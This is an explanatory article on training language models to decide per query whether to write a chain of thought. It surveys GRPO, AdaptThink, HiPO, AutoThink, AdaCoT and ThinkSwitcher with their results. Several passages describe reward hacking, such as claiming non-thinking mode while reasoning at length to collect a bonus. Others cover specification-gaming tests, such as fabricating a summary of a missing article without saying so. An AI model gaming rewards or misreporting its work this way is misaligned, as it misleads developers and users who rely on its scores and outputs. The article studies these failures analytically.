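# Choosing Reasoning Depth per Query in Language Models, and Reward Hacking in Its Training

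## Background: thinking modes, outcome rewards and reward hacking

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many current models can either answer a question immediately or first write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem. Long chains of thought greatly improve accuracy on hard mathematics and programming questions, but on easy questions they mostly delay the answer. Developers would therefore like a model to choose, for each question, whether to think before answering.

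Training a model to make this choice usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The choice is hard to train, and some runs end in mode collapse, where the model thinks about nearly every question or nearly none. In other runs, the model learns to mark a response as brief at the start, get the reward for brevity, and reason at length anyway. This is reward hacking, or scoring highly in a way the reward's designers did not intend.

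### What thinking costs and what it buys

Every token of a chain of thought takes computation, and the hardware must finish one token before starting the next, so longer chains take longer to generate. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) timed a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B300, a data-centre chip. The chip produced a token every 2.15 milliseconds for a single user, and every 6.35 milliseconds for each of sixteen users sharing it. At those speeds, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about 21 seconds for the single user and just over a minute for each of the sixteen. Longer chains can also cost customers more money. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, although customers cannot read them, and according to its documentation a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of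 thousands of them.

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) points out that delay depends on the chip, the serving software and the size of the model. Most studies therefore report accuracy and the number of tokens instead.

How much thinking helps depends heavily on the question. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without a chain of thought. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

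| Test | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 85.1% | 682 | 283 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 10,306 | 1,929 |

Thinking more than doubled the model's accuracy on the competition problems. On the school problems, it raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and used 2.4 times as many tokens. On the easiest level of a third test, MATH500, the model did slightly better without thinking. These are 2025 figures for a model with seven billion parameters. Today's large models would score differently on the competition and school problems, but the contrast between the two is what matters here. Zhu and Li use the common term "overthinking" for writing long, redundant chains of thought on trivial questions.

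### Two modes, and who picks between them

A hybrid reasoning model is one set of weights that can answer either after a chain of thought (thinking mode) or directly (non-thinking mode). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one way to train such a model. Its developers used different models to generate training data for each mode, in areas from mathematics to web search.

In both modes, a response has a thinking part, enclosed by a pair of special marker tokens, followed by the answer. In non-thinking mode the thinking part is empty. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the prompt already ends with the opening marker, so the first token of the response determines the mode. If that token is the closing marker, the thinking part is empty and the response counts as non-thinking. Any other first token begins a chain of thought. This first token is called the mode token.

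The mode token determines whether a response counts as thinking or non-thinking, but it doesn't limit what the model writes next. Even ordinary non-thinking answers tend to include some working, as the 1,929 tokens per AIME problem in the table suggest. Implicit thinking is text after an empty thinking part that serves as a chain of thought, with false starts, second attempts and checks. It is hard to measure, in large part because no sharp line separates it from a worked solution.

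Systems differ in how and when they choose a thinking mode. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of switching between modes, describes models that choose a mode as they begin to answer and models that start without thinking and switch if signs of uncertainty appear partway through. It also describes systems with a router, a separate component that reads the question and assigns it to a mode.

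Users can also influence how much a model thinks, commonly through a reasoning effort setting, which doesn't fix the exact amount. OpenAI's scale has seven steps from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". According to Anthropic's developer page *Steering thinking*, Claude models decide on each request whether to think, and the effort level changes how readily they do so. They skip thinking for simple tasks at "low" and always think at "max". According to an Anthropic help page, Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a request disables thinking, and it has a setting that limits thinking to the gaps between tool calls. The same effort label may not mean the same amount of computation in different models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five model families by changing only this kind of setting, warns that the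 settings are not fully comparable across providers.

### The choice as an allocation problem

Suppose somebody puts a price on tokens. Write $q$ for the question, $m$ for the mode, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ for the price of one token, in units of accuracy. The best mode for the question is then the one that achieves

$$\max_{m}\; \big[\,P(\text{correct}\mid q,m)\;-\;\lambda\,E(T\mid q,m)\,\big].$$

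In words: think if the expected gain in accuracy is larger than the price of the expected extra tokens.

The formula is simple but hard to apply, because the mode must be chosen before the answer is known. The person or system choosing has only the question, and must guess how likely each mode is to succeed and how long it will run. A question that looks easy can be hard. Even the finished answer doesn't show whether the choice was right, since a correct response in thinking mode might also have been correct without thinking.

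A per-token penalty can also produce unexpected results. In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, thinking gains 2.8 points for 399 extra tokens on GSM8K, or about 0.70 points per hundred tokens. On AIME it gains 29.3 points for 8,377 extra tokens, or about 0.35 per hundred. If a single mode had to be set for each test, any penalty between those two rates would favor thinking on the easier school problems in GSM8K but not on the competition problems in AIME. A fixed penalty for thinking, whatever its length, works more as people would want. Any value between 2.8 and 29.3 points switches thinking off for GSM8K and keeps it on for AIME. A non-thinking bonus, an extra reward for a correct answer given in non-thinking mode, works roughly like such a fixed penalty.

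Thinking helps more on some questions than on others, which a test average doesn't show. On GSM8K, the model gets most questions right in either mode, and thinking yields a net gain of about three correct answers per hundred questions. A model that could pick out the questions where thinking helps would get nearly all the benefit with a small part of the computation. Reinforcement learning is used to train models to do this.

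### Learning from a reward for the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential version of the method. The developers trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning. They rewarded correct answers, using a program that compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against test cases. The only other reward was for format, mainly for putting the reasoning between the thinking markers, and the reasoning itself was not scored.

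A reward like this, given only for the final answer and not for the steps that led to it, is called an outcome reward. The alternative is to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tried both and got better results from scoring steps, but this requires another model to score them, and that model can make mistakes.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that much of this research builds on. For each question, GRPO takes the following steps.

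1. The model writes several responses to the same question. Together they form a rollout group. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers used groups of 16.
2. A program scores each response, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score. What remains is the response's advantage: how much better it did than the average of its group.
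4. In the original version, the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. An update to the weights makes every token of a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of a response with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of the change keeps any one update from going too far.

With $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for the scores of the $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

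$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If three of the four responses in a group are right, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Each right response has an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and the wrong one has 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives +0.58 and −1.73. The update makes the tokens of each right response more likely and those of the wrong one less likely, with three times as much weight on the wrong one.

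If only one of the four had been right, its advantage before the division would have been +0.75. The group mean estimates the model's expected score on that question, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so an unexpected success gets a larger advantage than a routine one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

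Every token in a response gets the same advantage, from the mode token at the start to the last digit of the answer, whether or not the choice of mode affected the result.

Step 4, the division, is optional. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The division doubles the advantages in an evenly split group, but multiplies them by 4.1 in a group of sixteen with one wrong answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops the division and only subtracts the mean. The practical effect of this choice is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on a one-billion-parameter model over 80 training steps. Leaving out the division, along with a related correction for length, improved accuracy by no more than the difference between two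 runs of the same variant. Such a short run on a small model does not rule out an effect at scale.

An outcome reward can lengthen chains of thought even when it doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its developers interpret the growth as the model learning that longer thinking solves more problems, though Liu and colleagues attribute part of it to the way GRPO averages over a response's tokens. Either way, a reward for correctness alone gives a model no incentive to stop thinking about easy questions. To create that incentive, designers have to add a term to the reward, such as a penalty on tokens or a non-thinking bonus, and the model can exploit that term too.

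### Reward hacking, and what does not count as it

Designers can rarely compute what they want, so they reward something they can compute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift during training towards outputs that score higher on the computed reward but do worse on the real aim. It connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

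Checking final answers against a known result narrows the gap between what the reward measures and what developers want, but does not close it. A checker that is given only the answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess or an invented argument that ends on the right number. Learned reward models, which predict what people would prefer, are easier to fool, so DeepSeek did not use them to train on reasoning tasks. In a later stage, it used rewards based on human preference only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

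A non-thinking bonus is meant to encourage short answers to easy questions, but a model can also exploit it. If the scoring program checks only the mode token and the final answer, a response that starts with the non-thinking token, reasons for 3,000 tokens and ends with the right number earns the full bonus.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some people reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule. The paper itself uses the term "specification gaming" for actions that the developers or users did not intend and that score highly on an evaluation.

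Exploitation works differently during training and afterwards. During training, an exploit raises the score, so the response gets a positive advantage and the update makes the same exploit more likely next time. A finished model gets no reward and its weights no longer change, but it can exploit a specification, meaning the task's rules for how success will be judged.

In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model has to complete a set of tasks described in separate files, but one file, which should contain an article to summarise, is empty. The prompt mentions that the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. A model games the specification if it makes up a summary without mentioning that the article is missing. A model's exploit rate is the share of test runs in which it takes the unintended, high-scoring action. Earlier training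 may well have taught the model such habits, but the test alone cannot show that.

Both kinds of exploitation differ from honest errors. A model that misreads an article and summarises it badly has not profited from a flaw in the scoring. Some cases are harder to classify. In another of the tests, a model acts as a customer service agent and must send every customer a link for rating the conversation. If it omits the link after talking to an angry customer, it may be avoiding a bad rating, or it may have forgotten. The researchers therefore run the same test with a friendly customer and count only how much more often the model omits the link for the angry one, since forgetfulness should affect both about equally.

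A poor choice of mode isn't necessarily reward hacking either. A model that skips thinking on a hard question and gets it wrong has misjudged the question and loses reward. Mode collapse can also happen without any exploit. Implicit thinking is more suspicious, but models do some of it before they are trained with a bonus, so the useful measure is how much more common it becomes after that training.

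### What different kinds of study can establish

Papers that build a training scheme show that it can produce a model that chooses between thinking modes, and report how much accuracy the model retains and how many tokens it uses. They seldom isolate which part of the scheme caused the result. Mathematical analysis derives the behaviour a reward favours from the reward's definition. The result is certain for a model that meets the assumptions, but real training may not meet them.

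Training runs that change one element and hold the rest fixed give the most direct evidence of what causes mode collapse and reward hacking. These runs are often small because training is expensive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, citing limited computing resources. Comparisons of released models can include the large systems that people use. But two released models usually differ in many ways, and their developers disclose only part of how they made them, so it is hard to tell which of those differences caused a difference in behaviour.

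Text audits search non-thinking answers for signs of reasoning, such as the word "wait", to estimate how common implicit thinking is. Counting such words does not show whether the reasoning changed the answer. Experimenters can get better evidence by altering activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it writes, to strengthen or suppress reasoning and measure the effect on accuracy. However, an alteration that also damages other abilities can lower accuracy even if the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

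Tests of finished models measure how often a model exploits a loophole. They show what the model does in those situations, but not which part of its training is responsible. The results also depend on which loopholes are tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that take little skill so that they could test both weak and strong models, and they acknowledge that this may miss more complex exploits by the strongest models.

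## How models are trained to choose a mode

Most published methods train this choice in two stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of both long and direct answers, then use reinforcement learning with a non-thinking bonus to teach it when to use each. AdaptThink, by Zhang and colleagues, skips the first stage and uses an unusually simple reward, so it shows most clearly how the bonus works.

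### Where the choice happens

*HRBench* distinguishes three places where the mode can be chosen: in a router before the model, at the model's first token, or at a switch partway through the answer. Choosing at the first token requires no extra component because the model generates the choice as part of its text.

*Switch-Reasoner* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, treats thinking as a tool. The model chooses to reason by writing a token that calls the tool, rather than a thinking marker. Otherwise, it answers directly.

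Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, built on models' existing tendency to return to reasoning partway through an answer. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that the thinking was finished, but the model still resumed reasoning in 42.6% of its responses to AIME 2024 and 9.4% of its responses to the easier MATH500. They then trained two small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus a length penalty that applied only when enough of the responses in a group were right. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model resumed reasoning on 80.6% of AIME questions and 2.6% of GSM8K questions. Averaged over five mathematics tests, it used 32.5% fewer tokens than a version trained with ordinary GRPO and scored 1.2 points lower.

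That penalty depends on how many tokens the model writes, regardless of mode, so a model can't avoid it by leaving the thinking part empty and reasoning at length afterwards. Most research instead ties rewards to the mode token, which doesn't prevent this behavior.

### The supervised stage and what follows it

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows sometimes. A model such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B begins nearly every response with a chain of thought, so non-thinking responses almost never appear in its rollout groups. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning on example responses in both modes.

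In *HiPO*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built the fine-tuning data by sampling several responses to each question in both thinking and non-thinking modes and checking the answers. For each question, they chose the mode with the higher success rate, or non-thinking if the two rates were close, and kept the shortest correct response in that mode as the training example. They also had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write a short explanation of why that mode suited the question. The fine-tuned model writes such an explanation before it picks a mode.

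In the reinforcement learning stage, Deng and colleagues gave non-thinking mode a small bonus. When its average reward was at most 1% below thinking mode's, they added 1% of thinking mode's average to it. They also calculated separate advantages for the part of the response that picks the mode and the part that answers the question.

They tested each step on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

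| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Share of responses with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on thinking examples only | 73.8% | 12,667 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on both modes | 76.8% | 11,304 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on both modes, then plain GRPO | 77.0% | 11,049 | 79% |
| Fine-tuning on both modes, then HiPO | 78.4% | 8,842 | 63% |

Fine-tuning made both modes available, and plain GRPO then changed little. Most of the savings came from the reward and advantages designed around the mode. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) also fine-tunes first, until the model can produce either kind of response to any question, and then applies reinforcement learning.

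### AdaptThink's objective

Zhang and colleagues begin with a simple goal: use non-thinking mode as often as possible without losing accuracy. Let $n(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is non-thinking and 0 if it is not. Let $R(q,y)$ be 1 if the response answers question $q$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The reference model is the model as it was before training, and $\bar R_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is its accuracy on that question. The goal is then

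$$\max\; E[\,n(y)\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\,R(q,y)\,]\;\ge\;E[\,\bar R_{\text{ref}}(q)\,].$$

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so Zhang and colleagues move the condition into the objective and give it a weight $w$:

$$\max\; E\big[\,n(y)+w\,\big(R(q,y)-\bar R_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)\,\big].$$

Dividing everything by $w$ does not change which model does best. Writing $\delta$ for $1/w$ turns the expression inside the brackets into

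$$A(q,y)=\delta\,n(y)+R(q,y)-\bar R_{\text{ref}}(q),$$

which they use as the advantage. Here $\delta$ is the non-thinking bonus. They estimate the reference accuracy before training by sampling 16 responses to each question.

This conversion loosens the original constraint, which ruled out any loss of accuracy. A fixed weight allows some loss if the share of non-thinking responses rises enough. In the main experiments $\delta$ is 0.05, so $w$ is 20, and a rise of 20 percentage points in that share offsets a drop of one percentage point in accuracy.

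Suppose the reference model gets a question right in 12 of its 16 attempts, an accuracy of 0.75. The advantages are then as follows.

| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Non-thinking | +0.30 | −0.70 |

AdaptThink compares each response's reward with the reference model's accuracy, rather than with the group's mean reward as GRPO does. The model can therefore still learn from a group in which every response is correct.

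AdaptThink gives its bonus for wrong answers too, whereas many designs give one only for correct answers. On a question that the reference model never gets right, a wrong non-thinking answer has an advantage of +0.05 and a wrong thinking answer has zero. Training then favours answering such questions without thinking, which makes sense if the aim is to save tokens.

### Forcing half of each group into each mode

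AdaptThink has no supervised stage, so it obtains non-thinking responses by overriding the model's choice of first token during training. Of the 16 responses to each question, eight are non-thinking and start with the marker that closes the thinking part. The other eight are thinking responses and start with a common opening word such as "Alright". The model generates the rest of each response.

The forced tokens don't reflect how likely the model was to choose them. The update corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the forced scheme. As in GRPO, a limit on this ratio keeps updates small. The forcing lasts for the whole run, so the model keeps getting feedback on both modes even after it comes to favour one. After training, the model chooses its own first token. *When2Think* (2026)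 still uses the same even split.

Averaging the advantages within each mode shows what the training favours. With $\bar R_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{non}}$ for the model's current accuracy on a question in each mode, the averages are

$$\bar A_{\text{think}}=\bar R_{\text{think}}-\bar R_{\text{ref}},\qquad \bar A_{\text{non}}=\bar R_{\text{non}}+\delta-\bar R_{\text{ref}}.$$

The two modes compete for the probability of a single token. According to Zhang and colleagues, non-thinking becomes more likely only if its average advantage is positive and larger than that of thinking, which requires

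$$\bar R_{\text{non}}+\delta>\bar R_{\text{ref}}\quad\text{and}\quad \bar R_{\text{non}}+\delta>\bar R_{\text{think}}.$$

Training favours non-thinking on a question only if its accuracy plus the bonus is higher than both the accuracy of thinking and that of the reference model. The same reference accuracy is subtracted from both modes' averages, so it can't change which average is higher.

### What AdaptThink achieved

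Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table compares each trained model with the original model in thinking mode.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Non-thinking share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 83.1% | 978 | 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 4,887 | 1,782 | 76.8% |
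| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 31.0% | 12,073 | 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 682 | 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 55.6% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3% |

On average, the smaller model gained 2.4 points of accuracy and its responses became 53.0% shorter. The larger model gained 2.3 points and its responses became 40.1% shorter. Both models used thinking more often on harder tests and, within MATH500, on harder problems.

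Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach the model to choose a mode by fine-tuning alone. For each question, they took correct responses from the mode with the higher success rate and trained the model to imitate them. The 1.5B model lost 5.1 points of accuracy and its responses became only 2.9% shorter, so reinforcement learning clearly helped in this set-up.

However, the gains in accuracy could come from training on thousands of extra problems rather than from better choices of mode. In experiments by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, ordinary GRPO training raised the same 1.5B model's average score over five tests from 60.8% to 68.7%. A fair test of the mode choice would compare AdaptThink with a model that had the same amount of training but always used thinking mode.

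Some of the token savings also came from shorter chains of thought. The 7B model skipped thinking on only 6.3% of AIME responses, yet its average response became 17% shorter. The pattern was similar on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects that was not used in training. Both models skipped thinking on about 16% of the questions, and their responses became 39% and 32% shorter. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one.

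When Deng and colleagues ran AdaptThink on Qwen3-8B, it used 18.5% fewer tokens than their baseline that always thinks, with the same average accuracy of 73.8%. They were comparing AdaptThink with their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but the result suggests that larger reductions, of 40% or 50%, depend on the starting model and the tests.

Zhang and colleagues also compared AdaptThink with plain GRPO, which lets the model choose its own first token. The model never sampled non-thinking mode, so a bonus for using that mode could have no effect, and GRPO could only improve the thinking responses. Their length on MATH500 fell to about 3,500 tokens as training removed responses that hit the length limit and scored nothing, then rose again. With AdaptThink, response length fell below 2,000 tokens.

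### Changing the size of the bonus

To see how the bonus affects the trade-off, Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with six values of $\delta$.

| Bonus | Non-thinking on GSM8K | Non-thinking on MATH500 | Non-thinking on AIME | Average change in accuracy | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −32.8% |
| 0.01 | 55.6% | 67.0% | 19.8% | +2.8 | −36.1% |
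| 0.02 | 75.7% | 62.6% | 21.3% | +2.9 | −38.6% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 | −53.0% |
| 0.075 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 64.2% | +1.2 | −52.4% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 | −64.5% |

Even with no bonus, the model skipped thinking on most of GSM8K and half of MATH500, and its accuracy was the highest of the six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skipping thinking may be inherently better on fairly simple problems. The length limit may also have helped, because a chain of thought that exceeded it earned no reward.

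Larger bonuses generally shortened responses but lowered accuracy, and with a bonus of 0.1 the model did slightly worse on average than the original. The effect was greatest on AIME, where the share of non-thinking responses rose from almost nothing to 83.5% and accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%. This is consistent with a bonus that also rewards wrong answers, since a small model fails many AIME problems in either mode. The uneven figures for GSM8K suggest that results vary considerably between runs by chance, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

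### Why the model skips thinking on three-quarters of MATH500

The rule and the results seem to conflict. On MATH500, the original 1.5B model scored 80.6% with thinking and 67.2% without, and this 13.4-point gap is larger than the 5-point bonus. If every question had the average gap, training would favour thinking on all of them, yet the trained model skipped thinking on 76.8% of the questions.

This is partly because the rule applies to each question separately, and the gap between the two modes' success rates varies widely across questions. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues had the 7B model answer each MATH500 problem 16 times in each mode. In the four easier of the five difficulty levels, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. For problems where thinking didn't raise the success rate, any bonus for non-thinking is enough to favour it.

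Varying gaps could explain the whole result only if the gap between thinking and non-thinking varied greatly from question to question. Suppose thinking made no difference on the 76.8% of questions where the model skips it. For the overall gap to average 13.4 points, the gap on the other 23.2% would have to average 13.4 / 0.232, or about 58 points. That would require thinking to succeed, and non-thinking to fail, most of the time on those questions.

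The gap also shrinks during training, because half of the responses the model learns from are non-thinking ones. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Learning When to Think*, after training the same 1.5B model with a different method. On MATH, the larger set that MATH500 is drawn from, the original model scored 83.1% with its standard prompt and 70.4% when the prompt prevented thinking. After training, the scores were 84.4% and 83.7%, so preventing thinking lowered the score by only 0.7 points, well within a bonus of 5. If AdaptThink has a similar effect, many questions that fail the rule at the start of training will satisfy it later.

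The non-thinking answers also grew, from 1,256 tokens to 2,127. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fuller working or from implicit thinking.

### Separate rewards for the mode and the answer

AdaptThink gives every token of a response the same advantage. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the choice of mode separately from the quality of the answer.

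Training began with fine-tuning on 1.7 million examples. The thinking examples were questions in mathematics, programming and science, and the non-thinking examples were simple queries from real conversations with a chatbot. Because the two sets used different questions, a model could learn to think about mathematics and not about small talk without learning to tell easy mathematics from hard. After this stage, the 7B model used thinking at a similarly high rate at every difficulty level of MATH500.

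The reinforcement learning stage uses an algorithm called Hybrid Group Policy Optimization (HGPO). For each question it samples two responses in each mode, scores them, and assigns two kinds of reward:

- A reward between the modes compares their average scores, after adding a margin of 0.2 to the non-thinking average. Every response in the winning mode gets 1 and every response in the other mode gets 0.
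- A reward within each mode gives 1 to the better response and 0 to the other.

HGPO converts both comparisons into advantages in the same way as GRPO. The advantage from comparing answers within a mode applies to every token, while the advantage from comparing the two modes applies only to the mode token. When a program marks answers as right or wrong, the average of two scores can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a margin of 0.2 only breaks ties in favour of non-thinking.

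Jiang and colleagues used a learned reward model to score responses to questions without a definite answer, so they could also train on general conversation. They measured how often the model picked the mode that scored better, counting the mode with the shorter response as correct when the scores were close. On MATH500, reinforcement learning raised this rate from 34.2% to 71.9% for the 7B model and from 41.4% to 54.4% for the 1.5B model. During training, the larger model used the thinking mode less and less often, while the smaller one used it more.

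### An ellipsis and three training stages

AutoThink, the method of Tu and colleagues, changes the prompt to get the mix of both modes that reinforcement learning needs. They found that putting an ellipsis after the marker that opens the thinking part makes some models stop thinking immediately on some attempts and reason at length on others. With this prompt, the 1.5B model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 48.6% to 44.2%, and its average response shrank from 10,633 tokens to 7,453. The model skipped thinking about as often on hard questions as on easy ones, even when instructed to decide by difficulty.

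The basic reward is +2 for a right answer without thinking, +1 for a right answer with thinking, 0 for a wrong answer with thinking and −1 for a wrong answer without it. If the model is right with probability $p_n$ without thinking and $p_t$ with it, the expected rewards are $3p_n-1$ and $p_t$. Non-thinking therefore pays only if

$$p_n>\frac{1+p_t}{3}.$$

The next table compares this threshold with AdaptThink's, assuming that the reference model is no more accurate than the current model with thinking.

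| Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy needed without, AdaptThink | Accuracy needed without, AutoThink |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 67% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% | 40% |

AutoThink's reward can favour non-thinking on easy questions even when it is much less accurate than thinking. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, the reward favours non-thinking only if it is the more accurate mode. On questions that the model gets wrong in either mode, AutoThink's reward favours thinking, whereas AdaptThink's favours non-thinking.

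Training then has three stages. The first lowers the rewards of whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch, to keep both in use. For example, if 75% of responses involve thinking, a right answer with thinking earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −0.5 instead of 0. The second stage drops this adjustment and allows longer responses, so that the model can become more accurate in both modes. The third adjusts rewards for length, so that shorter responses earn more among right answers and longer responses earn more among wrong ones.

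After all three stages, the 1.5B model reached 51.7% accuracy with responses averaging 5,108 tokens, about half the original length. When Tu and colleagues left out the second stage, accuracy was only 47.6%. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 64.8%, and it used 41% fewer tokens.

They also trained two models that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both used fewer tokens afterward, but accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.7% for one and from 70.5% to 68.8% for the other. This supports the suspicion that much of the accuracy gain elsewhere comes from extra training rather than the choice of mode.

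A later paper with the same main title, *Learning When to Think* (2026), also relies on reinforcement learning alone but trains three modes. It uses a forced warm-up, a fixed length limit for each mode and a penalty that keeps all three in use.

### Setting the trade-off with penalty weights

Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, worked at the technology company ByteDance with a much larger model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 15 billion out of 150 billion. An auxiliary model first labelled each training question as needing a chain of thought or not, following written principles about matters such as complexity and subject. After fine-tuning on these labels, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

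$$R=R_{\text{base}}-\alpha_1P_{\text{miss}}-\alpha_2P_{\text{over}}-\gamma P_{\text{format}}.$$

The first term measures the quality of the response. Each $P$ is 1 if the response has a certain fault and 0 if not. The faults are leaving out needed reasoning, reasoning unnecessarily, and breaking the required format. Raising $\alpha_1$ should make the model think more often, and raising $\alpha_2$ less often. Lou and colleagues trained four versions and tested them on 15 benchmarks.

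| Version | Penalty for missing reasoning | Penalty for excess reasoning | Responses with thinking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | n/a | n/a | 0% | 47.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| Always thinks | n/a | n/a | 100% | 65.0% |

Randomly assigning 53.3% of questions to the model that always thinks and the rest to the one that never does would give an expected score of about 56.9%. Version 2 scores almost six points higher, so it is choosing well. Unlike in AdaptThink's comparison, the always-thinking model here was also trained with reinforcement learning, and none of the four versions quite matches its score.

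The weights give less reliable control over everyday requests. On 1,000 such prompts, version 2 used a chain of thought on 80.4% of those that needed one. Version 4 did so on only 37.0%, although its penalties should have made it think the most.

On real requests from ByteDance's users, version 2 thought before answering 3.2% of mobile requests and 12.5% of PC requests, and used about 70% fewer tokens than the model that always thinks. Lou and colleagues don't report answer quality for these requests, so we can't tell whether thinking less often made the answers worse.

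After a stage of training only on mathematics, where thinking nearly always helps, the model used a chain of thought for every everyday prompt that needed one and for nearly all that did not. Lou and colleagues prevented this by excluding the mode token from the update during that stage, which raised the accuracy of the model's mode choices from 50.6% to 81.3%.

They also had the fine-tuned model write a brief assessment of the question before choosing a mode, much as Deng and colleagues did. This improved its choices, but they dropped the idea because it would add tokens to every request.

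### A router without reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train only a router. In *ThinkSwitcher*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had a model answer mathematics problems several times in each mode and recorded its success rates. They then trained a small network to predict both rates from the model's internal representation of the question. The system uses thinking mode if the predicted gain in success rate is at least a chosen threshold. The threshold serves much the same purpose as AdaptThink's bonus, but developers can change it without retraining.

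With the 7B model, they compared this router with random assignment and with a separate text classifier, on seven mathematics tests.

| How the mode is chosen | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 64.6% | 7,617 |
| Never thinking | 46.0% | 1,079 |
| At random, thinking 90% of the time | 61.8% | 6,846 |
| At random, thinking 75% of the time | 58.9% | 5,918 |
| Separate text classifier | 60.7% | 6,021 |
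| ThinkSwitcher | 62.8% | 5,405 |

ThinkSwitcher used 29% fewer tokens than constant thinking and lost 1.8 points of accuracy. It was more accurate than either random scheme and used fewer tokens. Its advantage was smaller with the 1.5B model, where it scored 48.7% against 49.0% for the 90% random scheme, with 28% fewer tokens.

A router cannot make the model better at answering without thinking, so it does not produce the improvement that Tu and colleagues observed. But training the router never rewards the model, so the model cannot learn from it to reason at length in non-thinking mode.

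### Small models and checkable answers

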